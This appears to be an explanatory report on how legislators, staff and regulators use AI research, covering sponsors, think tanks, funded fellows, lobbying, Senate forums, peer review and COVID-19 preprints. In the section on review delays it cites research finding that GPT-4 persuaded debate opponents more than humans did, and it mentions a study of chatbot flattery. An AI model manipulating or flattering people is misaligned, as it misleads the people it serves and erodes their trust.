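In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. California calls that person the author and uses "sponsor" for an outside group that proposes and promotes a bill. Sponsors often help write the text, find witnesses and send background material to staff. SB 53 had three: Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode; the Secure AI Project, which works on AI safety laws; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Because the bill analysis lists the sponsors, legislators can take their interest in the bill into account and ask its opponents which studies they would add.

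ControlAI, a campaign group, plays a similar role in the UK. It drafted a bill to prevent the development of "artificial superintelligence", and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law.

ControlAI has briefed parliamentarians since 2024 on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the first 140 briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. ControlAI asked them to support a public statement and now counts more than 100 supporters.

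A signature shows that a politician is willing to be associated with a concern, but not which evidence persuaded them or whether anyone presented the other side. The campaign has had some effect in Parliament. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on an online forum, describes an amendment on catastrophic AI risk with 11 co-sponsors from three parties, at least two of whom had signed the statement. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back Sobel's bill, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

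### Think tanks as suppliers of science

When US government bodies cite policy documents that draw on science, they most often cite those from think tanks, according to *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026). The study covers about 2 million documents that more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations published between 1998 and 2021. It is not specifically about AI.

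The study examined policy documents that government bodies cited. About 49,000 of them cited no scientific publications, and these most often came from other government organisations. About 32,000 cited at least one, and these most often came from think tanks. The contrast was especially strong in Congress.

One reference is a low threshold, since a think-tank report can meet it by citing a single preprint. The researchers did not examine whether reports described the science accurately. Their data came from Overton, so a report on AI that relied entirely on arXiv papers might be counted as citing no science.

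Kim and colleagues also found that congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. Think tanks mostly cited their own side too, but less so when they drew on science. In those cases, both sides turned more to institutions without a clear ideology, such as RAND. RAND's work on AI and biological weapons may therefore be acceptable to more members than a campaign group's report, although the study did not test that.

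Some think-tank work reaches staff without ever becoming public. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". Politico obtained the email for its October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott had stressed that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said it was not yet final. Outside experts could not check the proposal for mistakes while staff were considering its ideas, as they could have with a preprint.

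### The papers each party cites

Democrats and Republicans rarely cite the same research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, 2025) examined 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from think tanks with a clear ideology. The study covers all subjects, not AI in particular. To estimate the overlap expected if party made no difference, the researchers shuffled the citations at random while keeping the totals for each party and each paper the same.

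| Papers examined | Cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All cited papers | 5–6% | 12–13% |
| Papers with at least two citations from congressional committees | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Papers with at least two citations from think tanks | 20.5% | 50.6% |

The first row understates agreement, because two parties cannot share a paper that only one document cites. But the overlap is still well below the expected level in the other two rows. Differences in subject don't fully explain the gap, which remained when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. For example, two think tanks on opposite sides published papers on the minimum wage that cited 62 studies between them, and only one study appeared in both. The left-leaning think tank had concentrated on who gains from a higher wage, and the right-leaning think tank on lost jobs.

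In the data of Furnas and colleagues, preprints made up 1.4% of the papers cited only by Democratic committees and 1.8% of those cited only by Republican committees. These figures are not comparable with the roughly 42% in public comments on AI, because the data come from Overton, cover every subject and end in 2021.

A follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that the overlap between the two parties' citations in computer science was only 20–25% of what chance would produce, compared with about half in economics. Papers that both parties cited were also older and less likely to be preprints. If this holds for AI, a new preprint will usually reach one party's documents well before the other's. All three studies share two authors and much of their data, so they are not independent confirmation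 of one another.

### Fellows in congressional offices

Congress has few experts of its own to check what think tanks send. In the 1990s it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced some 750 reports in 23 years. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says aides now come to him with a typical request: "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI." Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes several programmes that try to help. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff.

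The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives people with technical knowledge about ten weeks of part-time training, then pays them to work in a government office or think tank for a year or two. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the program in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows and offices choose each other. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year at the time. A fellow who can read a technical paper may notice limitations that a generalist would miss, but may also decide which papers the office hears about.

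The 2023 Politico article criticised the source of Horizon's funding. Open Philanthropy, which is concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal.

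Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract Congress from existing harms such as bias and misinformation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, asked about the long-term risks, "what is the basis for these claims?"

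Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. He later said Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the grant-maker had no active role in selecting, training or placing fellows, and denied that it was seeking profit. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

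Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", and that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This partly supports the critics' claims about how the programme first recruited people. But the article's evidence is about money and placements, and does not show that a fellow misrepresented a study or put a donor's view into a bill.

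AI companies pay for fellows too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, placed a "rapid response" group of AI fellows in Congress with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. According to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, AAAS said these five companies supplied about 35% of the programme's funds and foundations, non-profits and individuals gave the rest. Stretton's objection that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest applies at least as strongly here, because the companies would have to obey the resulting laws.

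### Company briefings and lobbying

Companies also bring their findings to Congress directly. Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics, counted $50 million in federal lobbying by technology and AI companies in the first nine months of 2025, Quartz reported. Over the whole year, Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer. Some of this money went to issues other than AI, and the totals don't measure the quality of the research that lobbyists presented.

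Industry groups also pay for congressional staff to visit companies. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, which is linked to a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with firms including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The aides included lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and staff of the two Democrats who lead their party's AI task force (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). Four days after they returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from enacting new AI rules for three years, as the industry wanted, but would also require large developers to undergo independent audits twice a year. The drafters had presumably written most of it before the trip, so the timing is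 better evidence that the companies had access to congressional staff than that they influenced the bill.

Another group, the Innovative Future Collective, has taken House and Senate aides to companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) traced the visits through travel disclosures and found that the group included lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A visit lets aides question engineers who know unreleased systems well, but the hosts choose what to show them.

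California's SB 53 shows more clearly what industry opponents can win. Staff wrote that the bill's author had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns" from groups including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also made developers' risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Opponents thus reduced the evidence the public will have, without having to dispute any study. Anthropic, however, supported the bill.

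In September 2026, developers and advocacy groups were also giving Senate staff feedback on an unreleased AI safety bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). That week OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, cited the company's own models and research in a call for national rules. Anthropic had also drawn legislators' attention earlier in the year by withholding its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. Senator Mark Warner praised the company's restraint, saying he was not sure that every company would have been as responsible, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. He also asked whom Congress could rely on to check a model before its release.

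### Demonstrations and closed forums

Legislators also see live demonstrations, which need no accompanying paper. In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing with a recording of an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Listeners could judge for themselves how convincing the imitation was, which they cannot do with a company's test score. But a demonstration proves only that something is possible. The presenter usually picks an example that works, so the audience doesn't learn how often the system fails.

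In late 2023 Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young held nine private "AI Insight Forums", where experts spoke directly to senators. More than 150 experts took part, according to the roadmap the four published in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The organisers wanted experts to challenge one another candidly. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* notes that some senators objected to the closed doors and to being unable to ask questions at the first forum.

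The mix of guests varied between forums. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 21 guests at the ninth forum, on national security, of whom only two came from civil society groups and one from a labour union. Most of the others were from the technology and defence industries.

Schumer began the eighth forum, on AI risk, by asking 17 participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI, and for a matching "p(hope)". They had at most 30 seconds to answer. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gave a figure above 10% but told Miller that he did not find an exact number useful. Stuart Russell rejected the question, saying that the outcome depends on what people decide to do. He also said that almost everyone who answered zero had a financial interest in AI. Nobody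 could properly support a probability in that time, and a senator who remembered only the numbers would have learned little about the evidence behind them.

*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, makes the participants' written statements public. Outsiders can therefore check the sources cited in the statements, but not how well participants defended those sources at the forum.

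## Why do reputation and speed count for more than peer review?

Officials usually want to know who produced a piece of research and whether it will reach them in time, and peer review doesn't settle either question. Surveys and interviews of legislators and their staff support this fairly directly, though most cover subjects other than AI. Nobody appears to have asked officials who work on AI why they cite unreviewed documents, so any explanation of why they do is partly inference. The best-supported explanations are that staff are short of time and rely on sources they know. Paywalls probably matter less for AI than for most other subjects.

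### How officials judge research

*Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), by Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas, reports an influential experiment on what makes decision-makers rely on a study. Weiss later explained the design to a university class, whose notes appear in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*. The researchers wrote two-page summaries of the questions, methods, findings and implications of 50 studies funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health, and showed them to 155 people who made decisions about mental health services. The participants rated each study on a range of characteristics and said how likely they would be to rely on it if the issue came up.

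The participants applied a "truth test", judging how good the research seemed and how well it fitted what they already believed. Quality mattered more when a finding was unexpected. They also applied a "utility test", asking whether a study pointed to something they could do or challenged current policy. Weiss had expected quality to matter only a little, and was surprised that participants favoured studies that challenged their own agency's policy.

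These officials therefore cared about quality, but they judged it themselves from a summary. If officials treat AI research the same way, those who already fear the technology will question an alarming preprint less than those who don't.

The participants were only predicting what they would do. Weiss's later work on DARE, an American programme in which police officers taught children to refuse drugs, shows that people can act differently from such predictions. She picked four states where researchers had assigned schools to the programme at random, and interviewed decision-makers in four school districts in each. All the evaluations had found that DARE did not make children less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Many districts eventually cut the programme back or dropped it, but about eight years after the first such results. Some kept it because they valued the contact between pupils and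 police, which the evaluations had not been designed to measure.

David Cash and colleagues gave a broader account in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), arguing that science is more likely to influence decisions when it is salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. *From regional climate models to usable information* explains that information is salient if it is relevant to people's decisions, credible if it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if the process that produced it was unbiased and fair to the different interests involved. Cash, Clark and colleagues drew on cases such as El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*.

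Peer review mainly supports credibility, but a reviewed paper can still appear too late to inform a vote, or come from people whom half the committee distrusts. On this account, the International AI Safety Report has an advantage over any single journal article, because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to comment on it.

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies of what helps or hinders the use of evidence in policy, mostly in health. The most common barriers were poor access to research (63 studies), problems with its clarity, relevance or reliability (54), and bad timing (42). Twenty-six studies reported policymakers' lack of research skills. These counts show how often studies reported each barrier, not how much difference it made, and most of the studies recorded people's perceptions.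 Only 11 reported observations of how officials used evidence.

### What legislators and their staff say about sources

The clearest ranking comes from *Role of Research in UK Parliament* (2017), a report by the British Parliament's science office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). In it, 22 MPs, 20 of their staff and 46 parliamentary staff ranked the factors that help them decide whether to read or use a piece of research. The table shows how three of the factors ranked.

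| Factor | MPs | MPs' staff | Parliamentary staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the source | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| Credibility of the methods | 10th | 5th | 3rd |
| Presentation | 7th | 2nd | 4th |

MPs and their staff ranked the presentation of research above the credibility of its methods. One MP told POST that "the first thing we look at is who is it from". One MP's assistant did use peer review as a sign of good methodology, but the researchers found that people in Parliament seldom distinguished rigorous research from other kinds of information.

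American staff also say they trust some kinds of organisation much more than others. The Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* describes an online survey of 173 employees of Congress and federal agencies. According to Associations Now's *Report associations think tanks have a leg up in advocacy game* (2019), 90% trusted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, and 88% trusted the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members. Think tanks scored 79%, lobbyists 61% and individual businesses 59%. Staff are therefore more inclined to trust a think tank's report than a developer's system card, whether or not anyone has reviewed either.

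Weiss also interviewed people in Congress, one of whom said openly that she chose research by its author and publisher. She ignored sources she considered too liberal but would listen to the Urban Institute, a think tank.

State legislators can trust a study because they trust the colleague who cites it, rather than its author. *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use*, from the William T. Grant Foundation, describes interviews with 123 legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin between 2015 and 2017. Legislators said that members who know the research well earn a reputation as reliable sources, and that colleagues then trust the studies they bring to a debate. Some also used research to cast doubt on the credibility of an opponent's evidence. An opponent might well point out that a paper hasn't been peer reviewed, even if none of the legislators relying on it had thought to check.

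Regulators may examine the content more closely than legislators' offices do. The former Environmental Protection Agency officials whom Topazian and colleagues surveyed in 2024, for example, valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Agencies have more specialists, and they may have to defend their reasoning in court.

### Does review take too long?

Policymakers often need research sooner than academics can provide it. A member of the House of Lords told POST that an opponent can put down an amendment the night before a debate, and that few academics could respond by the next day. For *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research*, Maisuria (2025) surveyed 47 staff who prepare briefings and answer questions for MPs, and interviewed 19, all of whom mentioned tight deadlines. Maisuria blames peer review for part of the delay, but the interviewee quoted on this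 point complained more generally about how long it takes to write up and publish findings.

The experiment on AI persuasion by Salvi and colleagues, which California's committee staff cited in their analysis of SB 53, shows how long it can take to publish research in a journal. In the experiment, people debated online against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponents, it was more likely than a human debater to move them closer to its side.

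| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Salvi and colleagues post the preprint |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 21 May 2024 | The California Senate passes SB 1047; EU governments give the AI Act final approval |
| 28 August 2024 | The California Assembly passes SB 1047 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
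| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| March 2025 | Senator Gounardes introduces the RAISE Act in New York |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini |
| 30 April 2025 | OpenAI retires GPT-4 from ChatGPT |
| 19 May 2025 | *Nature Human Behaviour* publishes the article |

The paper took 14 months to go from preprint to journal article, including any time the researchers spent on submission and revision. By then, OpenAI had removed GPT-4, the model they tested, from its main product. The main result barely changed. GPT-4's odds of increasing an opponent's agreement were 81.7% higher than a human debater's in the preprint and 81.2% higher in the journal article. A legislator who waited for the journal article would have gained some assurance about the method but missed every vote on SB 1047. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest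 estimate, it would grow about 15-fold in 14 months.

Conferences are much faster than this. Sharma and colleagues posted their study of chatbot flattery in October 2023, and ICLR accepted it the following January. METR's time horizon paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and at NeurIPS that December. SB 53 took most of a year to become law, so some AI research can pass review while a legislature is considering a bill, but not in the time a staff member has to answer a question.

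California's staff cited Salvi and colleagues' preprint in September 2025, almost four months after the reviewed version came out, so slow peer review does not explain that choice either. Time pressure may still have played a part.

### Do staff judge the author because they cannot judge the methods?

One staff member Maisuria interviewed found it very hard to tell how good a piece of academic research was, and was reluctant to use it without extra validation. Others felt reassured when research came through an intermediary inside Parliament. Parliament's Knowledge Exchange Unit links academics with parliamentary staff, and 21 of the 31 people who answered a question about this wanted the unit to send them academic work.

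However, a lack of skill can't be the whole reason. In POST's survey, 37 of 45 parliamentary staff were very or quite confident that they could appraise research, compared with 6 of 11 MPs, yet the staff still ranked the source first. Some may have overestimated their ability, but most felt they had an alternative to relying on the source.

Their employer also tells them to look at the source. House of Commons staff must be impartial, and under the guidance Maisuria describes, they should ask who produced the information, what the author's qualifications are, who paid for the work and why. None of the listed questions is about the study's method or whether it passed peer review. The parliamentary research handbook includes advice to check that sources are accurate, but Maisuria concludes that staff need more help applying the handbook's advice to academic work.

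Some interviewees found academic papers harder to use than think-tank reports because of their duty to be impartial. They often knew where a think tank stood politically and could balance it with another, but they couldn't easily find out an unfamiliar professor's views. Peer review doesn't help with this, since reviewers don't assess an author's politics.

Specialists also use reputation to judge research, but seldom on its own. In *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility*, 57% of biologists on grant and hiring committees said they normally considered the reputation of the author, laboratory or journal, or the journal's citation score, when deciding whether research was credible. For any one aspect of credibility, only 1% to 2% relied on these signs alone. Most also inspected the methods and figures, which takes time and training that many legislative staff lack.

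Committee staff are often the people who evaluate technical information for Congress, according to interviews and a survey by Harvard's Belfer Center. In the 1990s, Speaker Newt Gingrich cut spending on committee staff by more than 20% and cut staff at the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service by similar proportions, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. It is reasonable to infer that fewer people with more to read will rely more on names they recognise, but none of these sources measured whether the cuts had that effect.

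### Do paywalls, company secrecy or the habits of the field explain it?

British staff said that paywalls affect what they cite. One told Maisuria, "I would always reference something which was freely available to readers". The House of Commons Library subscribes to 27 academic periodicals and can buy or borrow other material, but staff thought buying or borrowing took too long. Another interviewee suspected that many colleagues never ran into a paywall because they never looked for academic papers.

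Paywalls matter less for AI research, because the papers accepted by conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS are free to read. Anyone could have opened the reviewed version of Sharma and colleagues' paper, but California's staff cited the arXiv copy. Congressional staff also have access to some subscription databases, which the Congressional Research Service lists in *Policy and Legislative Research for Congressional Staff*. Paywalls are more likely to block access to work in law, medicine or political science that AI policy also needs.

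Company secrecy can also leave officials with no peer-reviewed source to choose. Only OpenAI could report how its unreleased, helpful-only models answered questions about biological threats, and it did so in a system card. This is good evidence about where such facts are found, but the idea that secrecy helps explain officials' general lack of interest in peer review is an inference. Secrecy also applies to a limited share of what they cite, since few of the footnotes in the SB 53 analysis were to companies' own documents.

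Officials may also have picked up the habit of citing preprints from AI researchers. Most of the academics whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed called preprinting a norm. NIST listed at least ten reviewed papers only by their arXiv copies, much as AI researchers often do. None of this shows what the officials were thinking, and they might have just copied the first link they found.

Officials in fields with very different publishing habits also make little use of peer-reviewed articles. *Exploring the use of research evidence in health-enhancing physical activity policies* found that policies to promote exercise rarely cited such articles and drew instead on national and international reports, statistics and case studies. In European chemicals regulation, Jones, Burns and Arnold describe obstacles to using peer-reviewed academic toxicity studies. Preprints therefore probably don't cause officials'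 indifference to peer review. They are the most readily available research in AI, while officials in other fields use agency reports.

### When is reputation a sound guide?

A good reputation is useful evidence when the source has often been right about the same kind of question. METR's growth trend, for example, changed little when outsiders reanalysed its data. That is a reason to trust METR's next estimate of the trend before anyone has reviewed it, but it is little reason to trust METR's judgement about the likely effects of a law.

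Policymakers also have more reason to trust a source that has something to lose. Weiss said that politicians were more willing to listen to lobbyists than to researchers, because they knew the lobbyists' biases and believed that a lobbyist who misled them would lose credibility. But that risk only deters falsehoods that someone is likely to discover. A lobbyist who misdescribes a clause in a bill may be caught within days, because opponents can read it. A developer that misdescribes its private logs is much less likely to be caught, so its concern for its reputation is weaker evidence that the description is accurate.

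Fame is a poor guide to whether people are right outside their own field. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hinton was an authority on image recognition, but his advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how hospitals adopt technology and how demand for scans would change. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, though not the direction. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and witnesses cite laureates on whether people could lose control of AI, a question that involves politics, security and business incentives as well as computer science.

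Agreement between respected sources is valuable only if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose an official thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a report would be three times more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. Reading the report should raise the official's estimate from 50% to 75%. A second report of the same quality, based on different evidence, should raise it to 90%. If the second report only repeats the first one's source, the estimate should stay at 75%. An official who treated the matching warnings in the California Report and the International AI Safety Report as two separate findings would be counting the same evidence twice.

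Peer review can hide the same kind of double counting. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of a leading computer science conference in which less confident reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers by well-known authors. They also cite evidence that more than a third of reviewers at two such conferences had searched online for their assigned papers, which can reveal who wrote an anonymous submission. Preprints make it easier to find out. An official who trusts a paper because its author is famous and because it passed review may therefore be partly counting the author's fame twice.

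### AI tools as a source for officials

Policymakers also get information from AI systems, which can repeat a claim without saying who made it. Penta Group, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that 27% said AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. This put AI on a par with experts and web searches. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day.

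The most common use of AI was background research on policies and issues (42%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% vs. 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% vs. 23%).

A chatbot may summarise a preprint, a system card and a journal article in the same confident tone. A user who doesn't open the links may see neither the author's name, which officials rely on heavily, nor any sign of whether the work was peer reviewed. A more careful user could have the chatbot find the published version of a preprint in seconds. The survey figures don't show which kind of use is more common, because they measure how often policymakers use AI, not whether they check its answers.

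## What did governments' use of preprints during COVID-19 show?

During COVID-19, governments made urgent decisions using research that no journal had reviewed, and some of it proved more reliable than a study in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. When journals later published COVID-19 preprints, the main conclusions usually stayed the same. But officials in 2020 could check claims against daily death counts and large trials already enrolling patients, while officials who deal with AI risk mostly lack such checks.

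### Report 9 and the British lockdown

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London released Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), on how measures such as distancing could reduce deaths and pressure on hospitals. The team adapted a pandemic influenza model already published in journals to simulate how the virus would spread between individuals at home, school, work and elsewhere. Reviewers had therefore assessed the basic method, but not its use for COVID-19.

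The team estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain, and 2.2 million in the United States, if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. They called this scenario unlikely. A moderate policy of isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping over-70s away from other people would halve the deaths, but demand for intensive care would still peak at eight times hospital capacity. They concluded that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time", which meant distancing for the whole population, possibly for 18 months or more.

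Britain's first national lockdown began a week later, on 23 March, partly because of Report 9. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that their results had already informed policy for some weeks, but that they had reached their conclusion only in the few days before the report, after data from Italy and Britain doubled the estimated need for intensive care.

Several of the report's inputs were also unreviewed. The team took the death rate among infected people from a medRxiv preprint and adjusted it to 0.9% for Britain. The share of hospital patients who would need intensive care came from a doctor's personal communication, and the assumption that half of those patients would die came from expert opinion.

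*Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* criticises the British government for using Report 9 without peer review or ethics review, and proposes a standing committee that could review such work quickly. Modelling for policy did receive another form of expert scrutiny. According to *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, it went to a subgroup of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the expert committee that advises ministers in a crisis. The subgroup's members could compare different teams' results, which journal reviewers can seldom do.

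Another critique, *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, discusses Report 9 under the heading of "incredible certitude". The criticism is partly fair. Ferguson and colleagues warned of "very large uncertainties", but they gave their estimate of 510,000 deaths without a range. In their tables, the figure varies from 410,000 to 550,000, depending on how easily the virus spread. The death rate was even more uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. If deaths rise in proportion to that rate, the range becomes roughly 230,000 to 790,000.

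The team later released files for reproducing the main British results. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, says these files have a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which someone else reruns a study's code. The certificate is good evidence that the calculations can be repeated, but it does not show that the assumptions were right.

Nobody can test the figure of 510,000, because Britain did act against the virus. The forecasts for suppression are easier to compare with events. Using its central estimate of how fast the virus spread, the team forecast between 8,700 and 98,000 deaths over two years, depending on the measures and when they began. The UK had nearly 110,000 COVID-19 deaths within a year of its first confirmed case, according to *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*. The comparison is rough because the country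 did not follow any of the modelled policies exactly, but it suggests that those forecasts were too optimistic. The team was too pessimistic about vaccines. It expected them to take at least 12 to 18 months, but Britain began vaccinating in December 2020.

The main conclusion proved more reliable than the numbers. Forecast demand for intensive care was eight times capacity, so hospitals would have been overwhelmed even if the forecast had been three times too high. The warning that restrictions would be needed on and off until a vaccine arrived was also broadly right, as most people in Britain were still under some form of restriction in mid-2021.

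### A treatment that changed in a day

RECOVERY, a British trial of possible COVID-19 treatments, randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus a drug. On 16 June 2020 the investigators announced that one of the drugs, a cheap steroid called dexamethasone, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. Peter Horby, who co-led the trial, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2020) that it should become standard care for patients who needed oxygen. British health authorities adopted it the same day by sending doctors an alert, according to Mahase, in *Covid-19*. They acted before the preprint came out on 22 June and before the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial on 17 July.

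The preprint gave these death rates within 28 days.

| Patients | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.0% | 40.7% |
| On oxygen only | 21.5% | 25.0% |
| No breathing support | 17.0% | 13.2% |
| All | 21.6% | 24.6% |

The drug prevented about 12 deaths for every 100 patients on ventilators. Among patients without breathing support, the death rate was higher for those who received the drug. That difference could have been due to chance, but doctors had no reason from this result to give these patients the drug.

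John Fletcher, a *BMJ* editor who screened the preprint for medRxiv, raised problems that a journal reviewer might also have raised. The investigators had led with the result for the group that benefited most, but had not listed that comparison in the trial registry, where researchers record their plans in advance. At least 28% of patients were still in hospital after 28 days, so their final outcomes were unknown. Mahase also quotes Carl Heneghan, an Oxford specialist in medical evidence, who considered the evidence strong enough to start treating patients in intensive care.

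Heneghan's judgement proved sound. The overall death rates were slightly higher in the journal version, at 22.9% and 25.7%, but the estimated benefit was the same. The announcement was credible without peer review because the trial was large and randomised, public bodies and charities had funded it, and the drug was already in wide use. Officials would have had much less reason to act on a similar announcement from a company about its own new product.

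### The Surgisphere paper

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of about 96,000 hospital patients. It reported that those who received hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, two malaria drugs, were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, an American company whose chief executive, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May | *The Lancet* publishes the study; Britain's drug regulator raises concerns with the RECOVERY trial |
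| 23 May | The World Health Organization (WHO) pauses the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial |
| 24 May | RECOVERY's investigators announce that their data committee has checked the trial's own results and sees no reason to stop |
| 28 May | 120 researchers write to *The Lancet* with doubts about the data |
| 2 June | *The Lancet* warns readers of "serious scientific questions" |
| 3 June | The WHO decides to resume |
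| 4 June | Three of the four authors retract the paper |
| 5 June | RECOVERY stops giving new patients hydroxychloroquine, having found that it did not reduce deaths |
| 17 June | The WHO stops testing the drug |

Most of these dates come from *COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020). The three authors retracted the paper based on Surgisphere's data because independent reviewers could not examine that data. They wrote that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources", according to Health Policy Watch. The journal's reviewers had missed the problem, but other researchers raised it publicly within a week.

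RECOVERY's data committee could check directly whether the drug was killing people because the trial had its own patients. The check took two days, and the investigators did not have to judge whether the *Lancet* paper was sound. Other trials had to stop enrolling people. One was COPCOV, where the British regulator halted enrolment, according to MORU, a tropical medicine research unit. COPCOV was testing whether the drug could prevent infection in health workers, who were very different from the hospital patients in Surgisphere's database.

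RECOVERY's final result, that hydroxychloroquine did not work, does not vindicate the paper based on Surgisphere's data. Officials who stopped using the drug in May because of that data would have been right to stop, but for a bad reason. If every trial had stopped then too, nobody would have had reliable evidence that the drug did not work.

A weak paper in favour of hydroxychloroquine had already passed peer review. In March a journal published a small French study that had not randomly assigned patients to treatment. President Trump soon called the drug a "game changer", and on 28 March US regulators authorised its emergency use. Six days later, the society that publishes the journal said the article did not meet its expected standard.

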